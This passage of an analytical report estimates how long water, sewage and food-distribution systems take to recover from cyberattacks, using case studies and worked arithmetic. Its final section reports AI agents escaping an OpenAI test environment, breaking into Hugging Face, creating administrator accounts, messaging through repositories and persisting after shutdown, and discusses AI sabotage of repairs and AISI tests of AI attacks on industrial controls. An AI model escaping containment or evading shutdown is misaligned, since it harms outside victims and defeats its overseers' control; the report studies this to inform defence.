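East Point, another city near Atlanta, went through most of these steps two weeks before the cyberattacks. It issued a boil-water advisory at 2:22 a.m. on July 11 after losing pressure, and crews finished repairing a 12-inch main at about 11:30 a.m. the next day (City of East Point, 2026). Staff took 22 samples that afternoon and evening. The city lifted the advisory at 5:23 p.m. on July 13, according to *Notice of Boil Water Advisory Lifted / Canceled* (Echevarria, 2026). The advisory lasted 63 hours, almost half of them after the repair.

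Lifting a boil-water notice seems to take at least a day or so, even after a small failure. *Boil Water Notice Lifted* (Butts County Water and Sewer Authority, 2026) describes 24-hour bacteria tests after a main break. Quincy, Illinois, lifted a boil order the day after a break (City of Quincy, *Boil Order Lifted for Gardendale*, 2025). In Atlanta, a power failure at a pump station caused low pressure and led to a boil-water advisory (Atlanta Department of Watershed Management, *Boil Water Advisory Remains in Effect for Customers in South Fulton*, 2026). The city lifted the advisory at 3 p.m. the next day (Atlanta Department of Watershed Management, 2026).

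More money or staff can't make the bacteria grow faster. A positive sample also requires more flushing and another round of tests, which adds at least a day. If each of 22 samples independently had a 1 percent chance of testing positive, the chance of at least one positive would be about 20 percent.

### Texas in February 2021

The freeze that nearly collapsed the Texas grid also disrupted water service for more than 14 million people, about half the state's population, according to the Texas environmental regulator. Many had to boil their water. Treatment plants and pump stations lost power while pipes froze and burst in homes and under streets. Tanks drained faster because many residents left their taps dripping to keep the pipes from freezing.

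Leaks made the recovery much harder. Austin's reservoirs held about 100 million gallons, roughly a day's supply, and the head of the city's water utility said burst pipes had lost about 325 million. A utility can refill a tank only with the water left over after customers and leaks have taken theirs:

Refill time = tank volume ÷ (pumping − use − leaks)

Suppose a town of 2,000 people uses 200,000 gallons a day, has a 400,000-gallon tower and can pump 500,000 gallons a day. With no leaks, it can fill the empty tower in 32 hours. If leaks take another 200,000 gallons a day, filling it takes four days. If they take 300,000, the tower can't fill until crews find and close some of the leaks.

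Most Texans had power again by February 19. Houston lifted its boil-water notice on February 21, four days after issuing it, and Austin lifted its notice on February 23, after six days. For part of that time, some residents under a boil-water notice had no electricity to boil water.

When so many systems fail at once, samples can also back up at the laboratories. If 100 utilities each send 22 samples to a laboratory that can test 200 a day, the last samples go into the incubator on the eleventh day. A cyberattack on many utilities could cause the same backlog, though probably only if they lost pressure. In Minnesota, most utilities apparently did not lose pressure.

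Texas is a good guide to what happens when many water systems lose power at once, but it probably overstates the leaks that a cyberattack would cause. An attack in mild weather would not burst pipes in thousands of homes, though it might break some mains. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, told McLaughlin he worried that a hacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure swing.

### Asheville after Hurricane Helene

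On September 27, 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene washed out the large pipes from the main reservoir in Asheville, North Carolina, including a bypass line that the city had built to survive a flood. Crews restored water to many homes by mid-October and to nearly all by late October, but it was not safe to drink.

The flood had stirred fine clay into the reservoir, where it stayed suspended for weeks. The treatment plant's filters were designed for clear mountain water and could not handle so much clay. The city therefore sent out chlorinated but unfiltered water so that people could at least flush their toilets. Meanwhile, it treated the reservoir with chemicals that make clay particles clump together and sink.

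Once the water was clear enough to filter, the city had to flush the untreated water out of the whole network and test the water that replaced it. It lifted the boil-water notice on November 18, 52 days after the flood. By then, many homes had had running water again for about a month.

The workaround meant that for nearly three weeks the city did not add the chemical that normally keeps water from dissolving lead out of old plumbing. In November the city reported lead in samples from seven schools. Flushing the taps dealt with the immediate problem, but testing had to cover lead as well as bacteria.

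An estimate of 53 days is far too long for an attack that only locks controllers, because computer commands can't fill a mountain reservoir with clay. It is more relevant to an attack that wrecks a treatment plant but leaves the pumps working, because the utility could then supply water for toilets and firefighting long before it could supply drinking water. An estimate for such an attack needs separate dates for restoring flow and safe drinking water.

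### Wastewater

A utility can close a valve on a water main, but it can't easily stop sewage from arriving. Most sewage flows downhill to a lift station, where it collects in a pit until pumps raise it. If the pumps stop, the pit fills and sewage backs up into basements or overflows from manholes into streets and streams.

Suppose a lift station receives 100 gallons a minute and its pit has room for 6,000. The crew has one hour to restart the pumps, or two if residents halve their water use. After that, at normal water use, vacuum trucks would have to remove two 3,000-gallon loads an hour. In Plymouth, 14 stations were affected. Fourteen stations of the size in this example would need 28 loads an hour, which few cities could arrange.

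Plymouth's lift stations were therefore more urgent than its water towers. Many lift stations have a float switch that starts the pump when sewage rises, without a command from the control room, so they can keep working when communications fail. A crew still has to check each site for failed pumps.

Sewage service returns as soon as the pumps restart, without waiting for bacterial cultures, though crews still have to clean up any spills. The utility should restart these pumps before the water supply or at the same time, since nearly all tap water soon goes down a drain.

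Proper treatment can take much longer to restore. Most large plants break down waste with bacteria, which they keep alive by blowing air through the tanks. The bacteria usually survive a few hours without air, but a longer outage can kill many of them, and a surge of stormwater can wash them out. Operators can speed recovery by bringing in live sludge from another plant.

The bacteria that remove ammonia grow especially slowly. If an outage kills 90 percent of them and the survivors double every four days, the population needs about 13 days to recover. In cold water, the bacteria might double only every eight days, and recovery would then take about 27 days.

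People can use the sewers long before a plant fully treats sewage again. In 2012, Superstorm Sandy flooded the Bay Park sewage plant on Long Island, which took 44 days to return to full operation, according to the research group Climate Central. Most residents could flush their toilets throughout that time, but the plant released about 2.2 billion gallons of partly treated sewage, which polluted nearby bays. Seawater had also ruined equipment at the plant, so the 44 days do not measure how long the treatment bacteria alone needed to recover.

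### How long storage, fuel and chemicals last

Like Braham, the town of 2,000 people has two days of water when its tower is full. If residents halve their use, the water lasts four days. The table shows how long taps would be dry if the town could not pump at all.

| Time without pumping | Dry taps at normal use | Dry taps at halved use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | None |
| 3 days | 1 day | None |
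| 5 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10 days | 8 days | 6 days |

Saving water helps most when repairs take two to four days. In a three-day outage, it prevents a day without tap water and the boil-water notice that would follow, which would last at least another day. In a ten-day outage, the taps run dry even if people save water.

These figures are optimistic, because the tower may be half empty when the attack comes and firefighters need some of the water. The town also has to act early in asking people to save water. If it waits a day, half the water is gone and the rest lasts two more days, so the supply lasts three days instead of four.

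Residents may not notice that a water tank is running low, because water pressure depends mainly on the water's height above them. Every 2.3 feet of height adds about one pound per square inch (psi), so a tank whose floor is 115 feet above the street still supplies about 50 psi when it is nearly empty, well above the 20 psi minimum that Georgia recommends. The pressure collapses once the tank is empty.

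If the town loses grid power but can still run its pump on a generator, the next limit is fuel. The pump must run 9.6 hours a day to supply 200,000 gallons of water. A generator that burns 5 gallons of fuel an hour would use 48 gallons a day, so a 240-gallon tank would last five days. The full tower would then supply water for two more days, for a total of seven. If the town halved its water use, the fuel and the tower water would last twice as long, for a total of 14 days.

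To last 30 days without grid power at half the usual use, the town would need fuel for 26 days of pumping, or 624 gallons. It has 240, so it needs 384 more. One small delivery could cover that if the supplier can pump the fuel and does not have to serve hundreds of other towns first.

Chemicals usually last longer. If the town receives a month's supply of chlorine at a time, then halfway between deliveries it has enough for 15 days at normal use, or 30 days at half that rate. Flushing and disinfecting pipes would make it run out sooner. Without chlorine, the town could keep pumping but would have to tell residents to boil the water. A plant that treats river water also needs chemicals to remove mud, and may have to stop if they run out.

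### Whether small systems could stay in manual operation

Braham has two people in its public works department. To keep someone at the plant around the clock, each would have to work 84 hours a week, which they could probably keep up for only a few days.

A town with a well and a water tower doesn't need an operator there all the time. Three visits a day, each taking an hour and a half including the drive, add up to about 32 hours a week, or 16 for each of two operators. They could keep this up for several weeks by postponing other work. If one fell ill, though, the other would have to cover every visit, including nights and weekends.

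Braham's experience fits this estimate but may not fully test it. The mayor said staff were running the plant manually "instead of remotely", so its controllers may still have handled some of the work once someone was on site, which would be easier than running every pump by hand.

The number of sites matters as much as the size of the town. Plymouth had 16. If each needed a 20-minute visit every four hours, including driving, the visits would take 224 hours a week, or nearly six full-time people. A city of 80,000 can probably find them. A small town with just four lift stations would need 56 hours a week to visit them, plus time for the well.

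Small systems with a reliable well, a day or two of storage, pumps with local switches and two trained people could probably operate manually for several weeks. Small systems that treat river water or have many lift stations would likely need outside operators within days. Few small systems could operate manually for the months that CISA's CI Fortify program asks utilities to plan for.

Neighboring water systems could provide some of the help needed. Minnesota has nearly 1,000 community water systems, so the attack left most of them free to help. If an attack hit a third of them, there would be two potential helpers for each system hit, and many of those helpers would have only one or two operators.

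Contractors may be harder to share. The FBI and EPA noted that outside companies had set up similar networks for several of the victims. Suppose one contractor with four technicians maintains all 36 Minnesota systems in the CSIS tally, and each technician needs a day per site to reset the controllers, check the backups and secure remote access. The last four systems would not be finished until the ninth day. Skipping the backup check would save time, but a recent backup may be unsafe, because at least one utility found altered controller programs at several of its sites.

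Towns may also reconnect too early, because staff have to drive to sites more often while the equipment is offline. Williams reports that Georgia Tech researchers warned the owners of more than 7,000 exposed controllers, in water plants and other industries, but only 30 percent took them offline. A town that reconnects without fixing the weakness could be back in manual operation within days.

Braham's mayor said another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in new federal cybersecurity grants for states and towns, partly to improve manual controls at water plants. Even if all $3 billion went to water, dividing it among the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems would give each about $20,000, less than a year's pay for one operator. Spending the money on regional crews that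 many towns could share would probably help more.

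## Food distribution during a long disruption

A supermarket's stock of fresh food probably lasts about two days. Shops keep little because more usually arrives the next day. If a cyberattack stops deliveries, the food supply depends on how much is stored elsewhere and whether people can still find, load and sell it.

### How food reaches a shop

Supermarkets rely on just-in-time supply, in which goods arrive shortly before customers buy them. When a cashier scans a carton of milk, the shop's computer lowers its stock count by one. Once the count falls far enough, the computer orders more from a warehouse. Software there directs a worker or robot to each case, other software plans the trucks' routes, and the warehouse sends the shop an electronic invoice.

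This saves money and reduces waste, but every step needs electricity and data. If the tills fail, the shop can't easily take cards and loses the sales records it uses to place orders. If the warehouse software fails, workers may have to search a million-square-foot building for the right cases. Losing refrigeration is even more urgent because food spoils. The US government advises that, without power, food stays safe for about four hours in a closed household refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer.

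One company may provide several of these services. United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery wholesaler, also offers its customers checkout equipment, payment processing and data hosting, according to its annual report (UNFI, 2025). An attack on a wholesaler like this could disable a shop's tills as well as its deliveries.

### Where "three days" comes from

Days of cover means the stock on hand divided by normal daily use, so a shop that has 300 loaves and sells 100 a day has three days of cover. There is only weak evidence for the common claim that shops hold just three days of food.

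Protesters blockaded fuel depots in Britain in September 2000. Supermarket bosses warned ministers that "just three days of food" remained, according to a 2010 *Guardian* column quoted in Legal Insurrection's *There are only nine meals between mankind and anarchy* (2022). They gave this warning during a crisis, so it may not describe normal stocks.

The column added that Britain had been "nine meals from anarchy", a much older idea. Popik, in *Every nation is about nine meals away from a revolution*, traces a similar saying to a city official in Spokane, Washington, in 1952. The official meant that people panic after three days without food, which is easy to confuse with a claim about how much food shops hold. Hemenway (2011), in *Fear and the Three-Day Food Supply*, calls the American claim that grocery stores hold three or four days of stock a "scary factoid".

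Three days' supply is plausible for fresh food on a shop's shelves but far too low for the whole supply chain. UNFI held $2.1 billion of stock in August 2025. The goods it sold that year cost it $27.6 billion, or about $76 million a day, so the stock would last about 28 days. That average includes household goods and vitamins, so fresh food would run out sooner. If a fifth of the goods sold were fresh and had five days' supply, the rest would have about 34 days' supply on average.

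Even more food is stored further up the supply chain. The United States had about 850 million bushels of wheat in storage on June 1, 2025, just before the new harvest, according to the Department of Agriculture. American mills turn a little under a billion bushels a year into food. Switzerland requires companies to hold reserves of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, generally three to four months' worth.

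| Stock | Approximate days of cover |
|---|---|
| British shops, as their owners warned in 2000 | 3 |
| UNFI, all goods | 28 |
| Swiss compulsory reserves of staples | 90–120 |
| US wheat for food, just before harvest | 320 |

The largest food stocks are the hardest to use in an emergency. Wheat in a silo needs a mill, a bakery and two or three truck journeys before anyone can eat it as bread.

### How fast shelves empty

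Suppose a shop has three days of cover and its deliveries fall to 40 percent of normal. Customers buy a day's worth of food each day and trucks replace 0.4 of it, so stock falls by 0.6 of a day's worth. The shelves are empty after five days:

Days until empty = days of cover ÷ (buying − deliveries)

If worried customers buy 50% more than usual, the stock falls by 1.1 each day and lasts only 2.7 days.

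| Buying, compared with normal | Deliveries at 40% | Deliveries at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (rationed) | 15 days | Never empty |
| 100% | 5 days | 15 days |
| 150% | 2.7 days | 4.3 days |

In a mild shortage, with deliveries at 80 percent of normal, heavy buying empties the shop in 4 days instead of 15. Heavy buying similarly emptied filling stations during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

A shop's shelves can be empty while food is still arriving. The shop in this example receives 40 percent of its usual deliveries and sells them as soon as they come in. Its customers are short of food, but they would be much worse off if deliveries had stopped.

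### The attack on UNFI

UNFI supplies more than 30,000 locations, including Whole Foods stores, from 52 distribution centers and warehouses. On June 5, 2025, it discovered an intruder in its IT systems and took some of them offline, which reduced its ability to fill orders.

On June 13, day 8, UNFI (2025) said it was shipping and receiving goods at the "vast majority" of its distribution centers. It was still using manual workarounds and expected to be able to take more electronic orders over the next few days. The main ordering platform was back within ten days, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). In a filing on June 26, day 21, UNFI (2025) reported that it had restored its core ordering and invoicing systems. Its chief executive said in mid-July that operations were back to normal, though the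 company still expected delivery times and the share of each order it could fill to improve.

Fortune (2025) reported that some shops had smaller supplies of certain items, and Whole Foods said it was working to restock its shelves. A food co-op in Bellingham, Washington, whose main supplier was UNFI, warned customers that some shelves might look bare, according to Security Affairs' *United Natural Foods Expects $400M revenue impact from June cyber attack*.

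UNFI estimated that it lost about $400 million in sales, or 4.6 days' worth. If the losses were spread evenly over the 21 days before the June 26 filing, sales fell by about 22 percent. A shop that bought everything from UNFI and held three days of stock would then have run out after about 14 days, when the ordering system was already back. But the losses were probably heavier at the start. If they all occurred in the first ten days, sales fell by 46 percent over that period, and the same shop would have run out within a week.

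UNFI held about 28 days of stock, much more food than it failed to deliver. Its main difficulty was taking orders and loading trucks, so extra stock in the same warehouses would have helped little.

The $400 million is lost revenue, which is more than the attack cost UNFI because the company did not have to buy the goods it didn't sell. UNFI estimated that the lost sales reduced its adjusted operating earnings by about $50 million. That measure excludes another $26 million that it spent on outside experts or lost through spoiled goods and other disruption. The total is about $76 million before any insurance payments, close to the company's July estimate of $65 million to $75 million.

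In *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update*, UNFI said it expected its insurance to be adequate, but it did not estimate what the attack had cost the shops it supplied.

### The attack on Asahi

Asahi's recovery took much longer. The Japanese brewer, which also makes soft drinks and food, found encrypted files on the morning of September 29, 2025. Within about four hours it had disconnected its network and isolated its data center. Its staff then had no access to their business systems, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026).

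Asahi resumed brewing quickly, but its distribution took months to recover. Six breweries restarted on October 2, day 3 of the disruption, while staff took orders by hand, phone and fax, according to The Independent's *Asahi forced to take orders by fax*.

| Time after the attack | What Asahi had restored |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Production at six breweries |
| 64–65 days | Electronic ordering |
| 4 to 5 months | Normal delivery times |
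| About 6 months | Shipments of every product |

Asahi had usable backups, unlike many victims of NotPetya, but it still spent about two months containing the attack, restoring systems and improving security, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025). Outside experts checked that each system was safe before the company reconnected it. Tetsutaro Uehara, a professor of information technology, also blamed a patchwork of old systems that Asahi had inherited from companies it bought, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack Cripples Asahi Operations, Lifts Rival Brewers* (2025).

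The faxes and phone calls worked better than some reports suggested. Asahi's beer sales in Japan fell by just under 10 percent in October, according to The Star's *Asahi pushes back earnings release following cyberattack* (2025). Insurance Journal quoted an Asahi spokesperson in November as saying that shipments were at 10 percent of normal, but the spokesperson may have meant a 10 percent drop, or only some of Asahi's products.

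Sales at Asahi's three main domestic businesses fell by 10 to 40 percent that month, according to The Star's *Super Dry maker Asahi aims to restore logistics by February following cyberattack* (2025). From October to December, beer revenue was a little over 80 percent of its level a year earlier, soft drink revenue about 70 percent and food revenue about 90 percent.

If beer was at 90 percent in October and averaged 82 percent over the quarter, it must have averaged about 78 percent in November and December. December is usually the busiest month for Asahi's beer, so staff working by hand may have coped with ordinary demand but not the holiday rush. Asahi also offered a limited range of 107 beer products in December.

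The shortage of Asahi beer was uneven. One Tokyo bar that relied on an Asahi beer for 80 percent of its sales ran out within a week, but convenience stores still had plenty of Super Dry, Asahi's main beer, in November. A restaurant manager suspected that wholesalers were supplying their largest customers first. After an attack on food distribution, the same practice could leave small shops short of food, including those that serve areas without a supermarket.

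The attack cost Asahi nearly 40 billion yen, or roughly $250 million, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi Group's Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025*. Jiji did not specify whether this was lost revenue or lost profit, but profit seems more likely. Asahi's revenue in Japan averaged about 340 billion yen a quarter in 2024, so a 20 percent drop for one quarter would have cut revenue by nearly 70 billion yen. The attack affected only systems managed in Japan, and the group's worldwide revenue fell by 1.5 percent in 2025, according to Asahi Group Holdings (2026).

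### Why neither attack caused hunger

Customers could buy beer from other brewers, and a shortage would not have left them hungry. Kirin's beer sales rose by as much as 19 percent in October and Sapporo's by 13 percent, while Suntory's were flat. Even so, Kirin and Suntory had to adjust shipments of some products to keep up with demand, which suggests they had little spare capacity.

How long food lasts therefore depends heavily on how many suppliers are hit at once. Suppose five wholesalers each supply a fifth of a region's food, each can increase its deliveries by 10 percent, and shops hold three days of stock at normal demand. If one wholesaler fails and demand stays normal, the other four deliver 88 percent of the usual amount, and the shops run out after 25 days. If three fail, the remaining two deliver 44 percent, and the shops run out in a little over five days.

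The power also stayed on, so shops could keep food cold and take payments, and Asahi's breweries could keep brewing. Trucks had fuel, and UNFI's ordering system was back within ten days, probably before most of its customers ran out of stock.

Arizona State University's *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026) describes research on food movements in the United States from 2018 to 2022, a period that included a trade war, floods, drought and the COVID-19 pandemic. Food mostly kept moving, even when shoppers saw empty shelves in the spring of 2020. But the electricity grid and food companies' computers were working for nearly all of that time, so the research provides little evidence about an attack that disables either of them.

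### Models of longer losses

No modern country has lost most of its electricity for a year, so researchers use models to estimate how such a loss would affect food supplies. Much of this work comes from people linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five systems that food supply depends on: electricity, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and workers. The model tracks how a shortage in one affects the others over time. In such a model, a power cut might stop fuel pumps, keeping trucks off the road and drivers at home, so less food would reach shops even where warehouses were full.

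Researchers concluded that a cyberattack on the US grid could seriously disrupt the food supply, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. They also considered a nuclear explosion high above the country, which can damage electrical equipment over a huge area with an electromagnetic pulse. They found that widespread famine could follow if recovery took a year.

In a shortage, how food is shared can determine whether everyone gets enough. Suppose a country normally supplies 3,000 calories per person per day, including food that people waste, and supply falls by 30 percent. If the remaining food is divided equally, everyone gets 2,100 calories, the average that aid agencies often use to plan emergency rations. If half the population keeps buying 3,000 calories each, the other half gets only 1,200 each.

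Blouin and colleagues checked their model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela. The test is useful but limited, because the worst of those blackouts lasted about a week in most of the country, and Venezuela already had severe food shortages. A model that fits that case could still be badly wrong about a year without power in the United States, when there would be much more time for people to adapt and for equipment to fail. The modeled difference between the two American scenarios is more convincing than any exact forecast of hunger.

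*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimated crop yields without industrial supplies, using a statistical model that relates yields around the world to fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. In the first year, if farmers rationed their remaining fuel and chemicals, yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would fall by 35 to 48 percent.

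These estimates compare farms that use many industrial supplies with farms that use few. A farmer who suddenly loses a tractor may lack the tools, animals and skills of one who has always worked without a tractor, so the first harvests could be worse than the model predicts. However, much of the world's corn and soybean crop normally feeds animals. If people ate some of it instead, the human food supply would shrink by a smaller percentage than the harvests.

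The study also assumes that industry fails worldwide. If only one country lost its grid, others could send food, fuel and fertilizer. Jehn (2024) describes the global food trade as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones, so the amount of help would depend on how many exporting countries had been hit.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a scenario in which farming stops completely but infrastructure still works. Its results would be a poor guide to an attack on infrastructure, when food may be plentiful at first but hard to deliver. Shops can run out of food within days if deliveries fail, whereas smaller crops don't reduce supplies until the next harvest. For most attacks, estimates of food shortages should therefore start with trucks, warehouses and electricity.

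### Household stocks and rationing

Food at home is the most dependable reserve because nobody has to deliver it. Germany's civil protection agency recommends keeping ten days' worth. In the earlier example, with deliveries at 40 percent, a shop's three days of stock lasted five days. If every household also had ten days of food, the combined 13 days' worth would last almost 22 days (13 ÷ 0.6).

People have to stock the ten days of extra food before the attack, because stocking up afterwards is panic buying. Poorer households may be unable to afford it, so a public program would have to supply some of it.

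Public stocks are larger but take longer to use. Grain reserves help only if mills have power, so a government might do better to keep part of its reserve as rice, canned food or flour. It also needs to store the food in several places and keep paper lists of what is where, because a central computer system might fail in the same attack.

Shops can begin rationing within hours by limiting how much each customer may buy. This slows panic buying, but people can come back for more or visit another shop. A national system with ration books is much fairer but takes far longer to set up. Britain had printed ration books before the Second World War, yet food rationing did not begin until January 1940, four months after the war started. A government that wanted to ration food within a week of an attack would need the books, rules and staff ready beforehand.

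### Fuel and payment

Food deliveries within a region need little fuel. Suppose a city of one million people needs 2 kilograms of food per person per day, a truck carries 20 tonnes, and the round trip from the warehouse is 200 miles. The city needs 100 truckloads a day. At 6.5 miles per gallon, they would use about 3,100 gallons of fuel a day, so one 8,500-gallon tanker could keep the trucks running for almost three days.

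Giving local food delivery trucks priority for fuel would take little away from other users. Long trips from farms and factories would need much more fuel, as would generators for cold warehouses, and warehouse workers would need a way to get to work. But local deliveries could continue during a fuel shortage if officials had already chosen which filling stations would serve the trucks and put generators there.

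Payment could be a harder problem. During the Spanish blackout in 2025, many shops could take only cash, and cash machines need power too. Shops that store their prices only in the till may not know what to charge. A shop could print a price list every week, or sell standard boxes of food at a round price so that staff don't have to add up each purchase or find much change. It could also keep a paper record of what regular customers owe.

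Wholesalers already let shops pay later. In August 2025, customers owed UNFI, a US grocery wholesaler, $1.1 billion, or about 12 and a half days of sales, so a brief failure of the banking system need not stop its deliveries. A longer failure might, because UNFI had $44 million in cash, enough to buy goods for little more than half a day, and would need to borrow or delay paying its own suppliers. A government could keep food moving by guaranteeing those debts until the banks' systems worked again.

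## Whether an adaptive AI attacker would make recovery slower

In most of the earlier cases, operators could rely on completed repairs to last. An adaptive attacker would watch the repairs and act against them, so operators could no longer rely on this. If an AI system behaved this way, recovery times from past cyberattacks would underestimate how long recovery would take. But only some of the ways it might slow a recovery have happened before, and human attackers can already use several of them.

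### Attackers that return during repairs

An attacker can prolong a recovery by breaking what has been repaired. Russia has done this to Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones, and the red team on Plum Island did it with cyberattacks.

The best evidence involving AI comes from July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, analyzed the events of July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

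The agents had already got around one repair before they reached Hugging Face. On July 4 their activity knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' access and had rebuilt it by July 8, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That same day, agents used the service to reach the internet again, through a weakness OpenAI had not known about.

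The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, though, not to defeat the repair. OpenAI gave them another chance by restarting its tests on July 7. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The incident shows that AI agents can get around a repair quickly, but it provides little evidence about how long a hostile system could keep doing so against defenders who knew it was there.

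It also took OpenAI a week after the attack to learn that the agents it needed to stop were its own. The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and the company disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

### Proving that a system is clean

Once OpenAI found out, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding a group of servers, along with its database and storage.

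By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still operating, even though OpenAI controlled its own computers. On July 19, before the cleanup began, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. So an attack can resume through leftover keys even when the original attacker has gone.

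Suppose a utility has 100 compromised devices and its inspection catches 98 percent of them. Either of the two it misses could let the attacker back into the rest. A second, independent inspection with the same success rate would cut the chance that both inspections miss the same device to about 4 percent. But if the attacker has learned what the inspectors look for, the second inspection will probably miss the same two devices. The safest response is to rebuild or replace every device, which takes longer.

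The best-supported reason to expect slow recoveries is that operators have to check whether the attacker is still in their systems before restarting them. Human attackers can cause this problem without AI, as the delays at Colonial and Asahi showed. An AI attacker would make it worse mainly by hiding in more places or hiding better.

The cleanup also delayed OpenAI's other work. On July 25 the company stopped training and using the internal model that had driven the attack and all models derived from it. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, though the company was also strengthening its safeguards because of how capable its next model, Astra, was. No customers lost service, so this delay is more like a company's slow full recovery than a blackout.

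### False readings and forecasts

Repairers can also lose time by acting on false information. In past blackouts this happened by accident, but an attacker could falsify readings and change them as the repair progressed.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated one way an attacker could disrupt recovery. Some restoration plans rely on AI forecasts of how much electricity customers will use when their power returns. The simulation divided a small local grid into four electrical islands and fed false forecasts into the plan. In three of the four islands, at least one stage of the restoration failed, and the share of demand left without power ranged from about 1 percent to 81 percent.

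In the worst case, demand differed from the forecast by less than 1 percent (2,844 kilowatts instead of 2,822). An error this small could stop the restoration only because the generators that had to absorb it could not adjust quickly enough. The fourth island recovered because its generators had more room to adjust, which is why Chao and colleagues recommend keeping reserves.

The simulation counts a stage as failed if supply cannot match demand. Operators of a real grid would probably see the frequency fall, disconnect some customers and try reconnecting a smaller block. That would delay recovery, but it would not necessarily leave 81 percent of demand unserved.

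Technicians can further limit the damage by taking physical measurements that an attacker on the network can't change, such as putting a handheld meter on a line or looking at the water in a tank. Like the relay tests described earlier, these checks might add hours at a well-staffed utility and much longer at one with few crews. No one is known to have slowed a large grid's restart this way, so the evidence so far comes from a simulation and some accidents.

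### Backups, spares and outside help

According to Axios' *The Big One*, former US defense secretary Leon Panetta worries that attackers could use AI to cut power and disable backup systems so that recovery takes longer. Human attackers have already done something close to this by corrupting converters in Ukraine and wrecking Maersk's directory servers with NotPetya. An AI system might search for backups more thoroughly, but it could not erase a copy on a disconnected drive in a safe.

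Spare equipment is harder to reach because a transformer in a warehouse isn't connected to anything. An attacker would have to disrupt the factory, the railway or the records that show where the spares are. This is conjecture, and the effect would depend on what was disrupted. If an attack stopped a transformer factory for five weeks, as one stopped JLR, it would add only about 4 percent to the average lead time of 128 weeks. A five-week stoppage at a supplier of chlorine or diesel could be disastrous, because towns need these every month.

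An attack on many sectors at once could do more harm by using up the available repair teams. Suppose a country has 200 teams that can rebuild control systems, and each company attacked needs one team for two weeks. If an attack hits 200 companies, the teams finish in two weeks. If it hits 1,000, the last companies wait eight weeks for a team and recover after ten, even though the damage at each company is the same.

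There is some evidence that attacking many targets at once would slow recovery. NotPetya's victims competed for the same specialists, and during the Texas freeze failures of gas, power and water made one another worse. No cyberattack has yet disabled several essential services across a whole country for long. Kevin Mandia, founder of Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit one industry or a few targets, because it "makes no sense" to use up the best methods on everything. His argument applies to a government that wants to keep some weapons in reserve, but it may not apply to an AI system that nobody controls, although such a system would also reveal its methods by using them widely.

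### When repairers cannot trust their own AI

If an AI model were behind the attack, a company that uses a similar model to look for intruders or rewrite damaged software would have to either risk sabotage or work more slowly without it. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, has pointed to the danger of AI both carrying out attacks and providing information about what is happening, according to Axios.

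Of all the ways an AI attacker might slow repairs, the least evidence exists for responders losing their AI tools or being sabotaged by them. No utility is known to have lost an AI tool it needed for a repair, and no one has documented an AI system sabotaging a recovery it was supposed to help with. OpenAI's decision to switch off a whole family of models suggests how a tool could disappear during an emergency, but those models were internal.

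AI could also speed up recovery. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses. A utility might use a model to compare thousands of controller programs with clean copies, then have engineers check the differences, which is usually quicker than having them do the whole comparison. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk that the attacker had compromised it too. But AI can't speed up a water test or a technician's drive to a substation, so it would help more with evicting the attacker and rebuilding clean systems than with physical repairs.

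### How well AI can attack industrial controls

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can complete long cyberattacks on simulated networks. One simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. In spring 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

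A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. At 30 percent, an attacker that could try ten times would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

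An attacker may not get ten tries at a real utility, because a failed attempt might alert someone. AISI's test networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI is building harder tests with active defenses, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

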